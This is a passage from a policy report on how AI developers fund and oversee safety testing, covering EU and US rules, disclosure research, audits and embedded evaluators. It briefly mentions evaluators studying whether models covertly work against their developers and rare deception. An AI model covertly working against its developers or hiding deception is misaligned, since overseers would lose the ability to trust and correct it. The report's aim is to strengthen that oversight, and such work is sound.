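The checking clock would reveal a shortage of compute in some cases and hide it in others. Suppose the review in the invented case had required a hundred attempts. Without the processors, the clock would still have been running on 28 February, and anyone could have seen that the executive was releasing the model before the review was over. But if the executive had first persuaded the team to define the review as ten attempts, the clock would have stopped in mid-February, and the company would have appeared to complete its review quickly.

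Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this kind of gaming, so they want an independent body to define what counts as a complete review and an outside supervisor to keep both clocks. Until those exist, a developer would keep its own clocks and publish its definitions, so the numbers would be most useful for tracking one company over time, provided its definitions stay the same. Nobody has yet tested the scheme at an AI developer. Three of the proposal's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

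### What European rules require

A law can require a developer to give its testers enough compute, to report how much it gave them, or both. Requiring enough compute helps the testers even if outsiders never see the figures. If the law requires only reporting, outsiders can examine the figures, but the testers may be as short of compute as before.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains both duties. It explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code applies only to companies that sign it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. A company that declines, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025),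 the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, with powers that include demanding information and recalling models.

The Code is unusually specific about resources. Under its appendix on model evaluation, testing teams must have "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also have adequate staff, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that might make a model look less capable than it is. They must have time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must get adequate resources on the same terms. Some testers reportedly had less than a week with o3. That was before the Code, but by its standard such a short period would need a good justification.

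The Code gives a way to estimate how much compute is "adequate", though it doesn't set a number. It requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could afford attempts of 50 million tokens, a test that stops at 2.5 million would be hard to defend as adequate. An executive could still dispute who the likely attackers are and how much they would spend.

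Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company's management body to oversee the allocation of resources, including "computational resources", to everyone responsible for managing severe risks. "Management body" covers both executives and the board that supervises them, so the wording still allows a chief executive who wants a launch to decide the allocation.

The same commitment does separate some duties. A larger company is presumed to have divided its responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of risk assessments does not also run research or product development. That would remove the conflict that arises when the head of research also runs the tests, but the executive might still have to ask the head of research for processors.

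### What European regulators get to see

Under the Code, developers report mainly through a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report must describe how the company tested the model and elicited its capabilities, what resources it gave internal and outside testers, and how it decided to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help it spot broken tools or attempts that ended too soon.

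These provisions don't expressly require companies to disclose compute requests that an allocator refused. A company could describe the compute it provided for ten attempts without mentioning the ninety it refused. The Code does require companies to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. A refusal of this size should arguably count as a key decision, but the AI Office would see it only if an official knew to ask for it.

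The information can also arrive late. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The interim version has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, but it doesn't have to describe the testers' resources. The regulator could therefore see the executive's conclusion up to three weeks before learning what resources the testers had.

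The public may learn much less. Companies publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce severe risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to describe the resources behind them.

One exemption in the Code could give companies a reason to test less thoroughly. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already meets the Code's conditions. Qualifying depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on light-weight benchmarks, and a tight evaluation budget can hold scores down. The Code tells companies to allow a wide margin for measurement errors in this comparison, which reduces the problem if they apply it honestly.

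### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), large developers must publish a frontier safety policy and comply with it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The section doesn't require developers to use a minimum amount of evaluation compute or to disclose how much they used.

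The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same summaries but asks developers to describe their policies "in detail". Large private developers will also have to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. That could reveal an approver's large shareholding, but not a smaller one or a launch bonus.

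| Rules | Duty to provide testing resources | Duty to report them | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Adequate compute, staff, engineering support and time | A description of the resources provided | AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
| SB 53 | Only what the developer's own policy promises | No compute figure; extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public, with redactions |
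| RAISE Act | Only what the developer's own policy promises | No compute figure; extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public, with redactions |

Both states can fine a large developer that breaks its own published policy, by up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. If a policy promised a hundred attempts at every hacking test, the executive in the invented case would have risked a fine by stopping at ten. But the threat of fines also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the number out of the policy, because a promise of "sufficient resources" is much harder to break. New York's demand for detail discourages such vague promises, but a court or the state would have to decide how much detail is enough.

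The two laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it refused most of the planned tests and then announced that it had tested the model thoroughly, but probably not if it accurately reported ten failed attempts.

Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects staff in California who work on risk assessment when they report a problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The law could therefore protect a tester who reports an executive for breaking a published promise of compute. Without such a promise, the tester would need grounds to believe the model was dangerous, and the test the executive refused compute for might have provided those grounds.

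### When advisers admit a conflict

Readers would learn from the last row of the disclosure table that the person who refused the compute also wanted the launch. Experiments suggest that this kind of admission can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who could examine the jar closely sent each estimator a suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

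Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Estimators told about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

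Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. An executive who has told the board about a dual role might likewise feel less obliged to give a balanced account of the tests.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A board could create similar conditions by getting the testing figures directly from the testers and discussing them after the executive leaves the room.

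### When disclosure helps

The advisers in the coin experiment could not get rid of their conflict. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one. When they had to disclose their choice, more of them avoided the conflict so they would have nothing to admit. An executive who approves releases can often hand the testing budget to someone else, and might do so if the developer had to disclose who made each decision. The requirement would have less effect on a founder who has nobody to take over either job.

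The threat of punishment also seems to help. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. A board that can cut an executive's bonus or reject a release has this power, while a customer who reads a system card can only buy from someone else.

These experiments all had small stakes, and a company director should know more about an executive than the students knew about their advisers. More importantly, the estimators learned only that their adviser had a reason to exaggerate. They had to guess by how much, without getting a closer look at the coins. Most rows in the disclosure table provide information about the evaluation itself. A director who knows that the team planned a hundred attempts and made ten does not have to guess how much to discount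 the executive's claim that testing was "thorough".

The figures on testing are therefore more valuable than the admission of a conflict. A company that published only the admission would be doing something close to the coin experiment. The figures have weaknesses too, since readers may still judge a small clean test too favourably, and in some circumstances making testing visible discourages a company from testing at all. A short explanation of what ten clean attempts can and cannot rule out would help directors more than a raw table.

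### Trade secrets and competition

Developers can reasonably keep some compute figures private. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report how much of their internal inference goes to models used for important work inside the company. They acknowledge that this figure could reveal research strategy. Disclosing a sudden shift towards internal use might also prompt rivals to speed up their own work.

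They recommend publishing a normalised figure or a general summary where possible. If that would not work, as with raw processor-hours, the company would give the details to a regulator in a private report or to an outside party under a confidentiality agreement. Their proposal concerns models used inside companies, but the method is easy to apply to evaluation compute. For example, a company could report that it granted 40% of the compute its testers requested, without revealing how many processors it owns.

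The trade-secret objection is weak for token limits and numbers of attempts. A rival learns little of commercial value from knowing that a hacking test stopped at 20 million tokens, and a rival with access to the model could run its own tests. The objection is stronger for total compute, plans for unreleased models and the design of private tests. California and New York already let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

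Security is a better reason for withholding some results. If a published chart showed that a model starts breaking into networks at 30 million tokens, criminals would know how many tokens to use. The board and the regulator need that chart, but for the public it could be enough to state that the score was still rising at the highest token budget tested.

Published budgets could also affect how rivals behave. Charnock and colleagues think openness may lead companies to compete for a reputation as the most responsible. But a company might also learn that its rivals test less, which would give its executives an argument for cutting back. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. A required minimum would limit such cuts. Without one, a regulator should watch for budgets falling towards the lowest published figure.

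Small developers have less time to spare for preparing these reports, and the EU Code lets smaller companies provide less detail. But the most useful public disclosure can be very short. In the invented case, the company could have written that its team planned a hundred attempts and made ten, and that the executive who approved the release had refused the compute for the other ninety.

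## Who can check how evaluation compute was allocated?

A company could report that its testers made all ten of their planned attempts, when their first plan had called for a hundred. Readers of the published figures could not detect the cut, but a reviewer with access to the company's records could. How much the reviewer can do about it depends on whether they have the power to see the requests an allocator refused, order more testing, delay a release and fund their own work. Most of the people and bodies that could review compute allocation at AI developers have only one or two of these powers.

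### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) applies a common model of risk management to AI developers. The first line is the managers who run the risky activity, and the second is the risk and compliance specialists who challenge them. Internal audit is the third line, and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

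In the invented case, the executive and the testing team would be in the first line. A compliance officer in the second line could have asked in February why the executive refused the processors. An internal auditor reviewing a year of requests in June might have found that the company had turned down the testers nine times and the product teams once. That would be too late for the March launch, but the board would learn of a pattern it couldn't have seen from any single request.

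In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. An auditor trained in accounting can count refused requests but may not know whether ten attempts at a simulated network were enough. The company could lend the auditor a tester who works on a different model. Capture is harder to prevent, but having the board set the auditors' budget and pay helps.

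### Complaints from staff

A tester can complain before the launch, while there is still time to run the missing tests. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient has to be a board member. Without that rule, a tester who was refused compute might have to complain to the person who refused it.

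The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the RSO. An executive outside the RSO's team probably still reports to the chief executive, so a tester with such a complaint would also want to take it to the board member.

Complaints may also reach the board slowly. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but it updates the board on complaints only once a quarter, unless a substantiated complaint involves a material safety risk. The team in the invented case had two weeks between its request and the launch. A complaint in mid-February could have reached the directors in April, when customers had been using the model for a month. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by sending any complaint about missing tests to a director within two days.

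Other employees may notice a gap in the testing even if the testers keep quiet. Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff, and some of them will know what the testers planned. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, which removes one of the fears that kept Kahn's sources at OpenAI anonymous.

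### The yearly outside review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept the main procedural promises in its policy. The review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the RSO oversaw resource allocation without asking whether the testers had enough.

An earlier version of the policy was easier to audit on this point because it mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. If that meant 1% of training compute, testers of a model trained on 10,000 processors for 100 days would have been entitled to 10,000 processor-days. A reviewer could have quickly checked that against the processor logs. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this and other specific figures with more general requirements, such as matching the effort it expects from potential adversaries.

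Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. That concern is reasonable, but the company could have kept a number and revised it for each model. A reviewer can't easily test a promise to match adversaries, and the EU Code's similar standard has the same problem.

### Boards that can stop a launch

OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, and OpenAI's framework makes those same leaders responsible for resourcing the work. If they leave a refused request for compute out of the briefing, the committee may have no reason to delay the release.

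The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that, under OpenAI's restructuring, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. This rules out the most obvious secondary interest as a reason for approving a launch, but personal reputation or friendship with the chief executive could still influence a director. The requirement also doesn't help if directors are never told that tests are missing.

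Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review take place before the board's, and may later require this.

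Reviewers of a Risk Report can ask for better evidence but cannot require it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on surveys of how staff used the company's models. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning. If a hacking test used too few attempts, a reviewer could similarly ask for more, but Anthropic could decline.

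### What audit committees can pay for

US company law offers a model for giving a board committee its own money. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 301, the audit committee of a company listed on a US stock exchange hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, and the committee must have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting.

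The last requirement matters most here, because the committee sets the amount of compute. When Congress required adequate funding for the Pentagon's test office, it let the Secretary of Defense decide how much was adequate.

A safety committee would need more than money, however, because an AI tester needs the model, and a developer will rarely let an unreleased model leave its own secure systems. A committee with $10 million might therefore be unable to buy a single useful attempt. Financial auditing is different because an auditor mostly needs people and records, and a committee can pay for people. The equivalent of section 301 for a safety committee would be a right to use the company's own processors, in an amount the committee decides, along with engineers to prepare the model.

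Directors could misuse their right to order tests. They lose little from a delay and would look bad after a disaster, so they might order tests that no longer affect the decision. A yearly ceiling would limit the waste, and the committee could exceed it only by giving reasons to the full board.

### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

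- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The internal team is close to what Schuett proposed, and the board committee resembles an audit committee. The accord's best feature is its reporting lines, because the committee would hear directly from the checkers and not only from the chief executive. But these layers don't guarantee that the checkers get compute or that the committee has its own budget. An auditor who asks only whether a control "works" might pass a company whose testers ran every test on the list but made only a tenth of the attempts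 they wanted.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't specify how deeply an auditor should look. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 and led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A board committee could use a similar scale to specify the level of assurance it wants.

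Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty to be audited would make it harder for a company to cancel an audit it disliked. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own published policy, they will have no violation to report when an executive refuses compute that the policy did not promise.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access".

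Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public account of the work (METR, 2026).

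Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

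This may be the best opportunity any outsider has to check how a developer allocates compute. Anthropic's announcement gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators access instead. METR could therefore ask to see a refused request for compute and, in principle, interview the tester and the allocator. But METR would have to choose to examine compute allocation, since its work covers risks, incidents and safety practices in general. Legally privileged material is also off limits, so METR might not see a refusal that the company's lawyers had discussed.

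Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in that tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Even six people with full access may be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Six people may be enough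 to check compute allocation, though, because a year's refused requests for testing would probably be a small set of documents, if the company kept them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took longer and agreed to less. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, including that a company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

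| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
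| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some |

Four months is a great improvement on less than a week, and much longer than the six days on site that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit eventually got for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information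 for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

The rules about talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

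Suppose the leader of the hypothetical testing team wanted to tell Apollo that her team had been refused processors. If she was not on the approved list, her employer would find out that she had approached Apollo before she could explain why. If she was on it, Apollo would hear her account but would need OpenAI's confirmation, or a copy of the request, before publishing it. These restrictions protect the company from gossip, which is a fair aim. They also make written records much more valuable to an evaluator than conversations, and an executive can refuse compute without putting the refusal in writing.

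### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Several AI safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed after he served as its technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

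OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. According to the newsletter thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from volunteering information to the new evaluators.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for an independent assessment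 of safety controls but does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI could meet its terms without keeping Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the pledge, but for evaluation compute, the scope of the assessments matters more than the missing Slack access. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR could examine its chosen training run thoroughly without learning whether anyone had refused the release testers' requests. Transluce may come closest, since it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

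### When the developer supplies the evaluators' compute

OpenAI is providing Apollo and Transluce with the compute for their independent tests. An outsider checking whether the company gives its own testers too little compute could therefore run short too, for the same reason. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position when the factories they inspected chose and paid them.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute and supplies the devices and infrastructure. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce wanted 10,000 replies from a model but had enough compute for only 1,000, it could easily miss a rare kind of deception.

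Transluce has two protections that the team in the invented case lacked. It will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. If OpenAI counts requests for compute as requests for access, Transluce's report would be one of the first public records of refused evaluation compute at any AI developer.

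Both protections have gaps. A dispute that took two weeks to resolve would use up a third of the six-week pilot, so Transluce might settle for less compute. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including those still awaiting a release decision. The committee will get the complete report, so it could act on a problem that the public never hears about.

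METR's terms at OpenAI are better in one respect. The two agree on the resources beforehand, and METR then decides how to use them within the chosen training run. OpenAI can set a tight limit, but it can't steer the compute towards tests the model will probably pass.

OpenAI has paid evaluators in compute before. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to check safety claims and protect against blind spots. Stan Ventures, a secondary source, reported that the company compensates assessors with funding or subsidised compute and never ties payment to the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but an evaluator may still hope for a second contract. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy on outside reviewers, which rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with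 Anthropic and similar companies.

Evaluators must depend on developers to some extent while unreleased models run only on the developers' processors. A developer can still give up its discretion over the evaluators' compute during testing. It could reserve a fixed amount before the evaluators see any results, let them divide it, and allow a board committee to add more within two days of a request. The developer would lose some flexibility, but it could use any processors the evaluators did not need.

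These evaluators can publish, complain to a board or refuse to provide an assessment, but none of them can delay a release. In February 2026, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model that month without one. A refusal like this lets readers know they have one less reason to trust a model.

### Reviewing a release afterwards

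Some releases will go ahead before anyone independent has looked at the testing, so a board needs to be able to check them later. It should review a few releases chosen at random, as well as every release for which an allocator refused a request for compute. If it reviews only models that have caused trouble, it will miss equally careless decisions that turned out well.

Whoever checks the allocation should have no stake in the launch and should report to a board committee. Before telling the executives which release is under review, the committee should order the company to preserve its records.

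| What to pull | What to ask | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every dated version of the test plan | Which tests disappeared, and when? | The company cut a test for a severe danger without a technical reason |
| Compute requests, replies and processor logs | Who refused, and were the processors really busy? | The approver or a subordinate refused, and the stated reason was false |
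| Raw records of each attempt | Do the attempts match the report, and did a limit or broken tool end them? | The report left out successes, or the model was still progressing when it ran out of tokens |
| The papers the approver and the board read | Did they know which tests were missing? | They relied on tests that nobody had run |
| Incident reports since the launch | Has the model done anything the tests suggested it could not? | It has done so in a way that could cause severe harm |

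The reviewer should first interview the testers in private and ask what compute they would have requested if they had expected to get it. Otherwise, a team that had given up asking would look like a team with enough compute. The reviewer should also judge the allocation decision by what people knew when they made it, and do so before reading the incident reports, since a later disaster can make a reasonable refusal of compute look reckless.

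A board should not need proof of a bad motive to reopen a decision. If it read "nothing found" and assumed sixty runs when there had been ten, it should reopen the decision even if the refusal was honest. If the reviewer finds that someone hid or falsified a result, the company should investigate that separately so that an argument about blame does not delay the missing tests.

The committee would then restrict the model's riskiest uses, order the company to provide the compute, and ask a different approver to decide again. In the invented case, the team would make its other ninety attempts. If the model broke in on the 43rd, the new approver could withdraw it or limit it to vetted customers. If the company had already published the weights, it could only warn the people whose networks were at risk.
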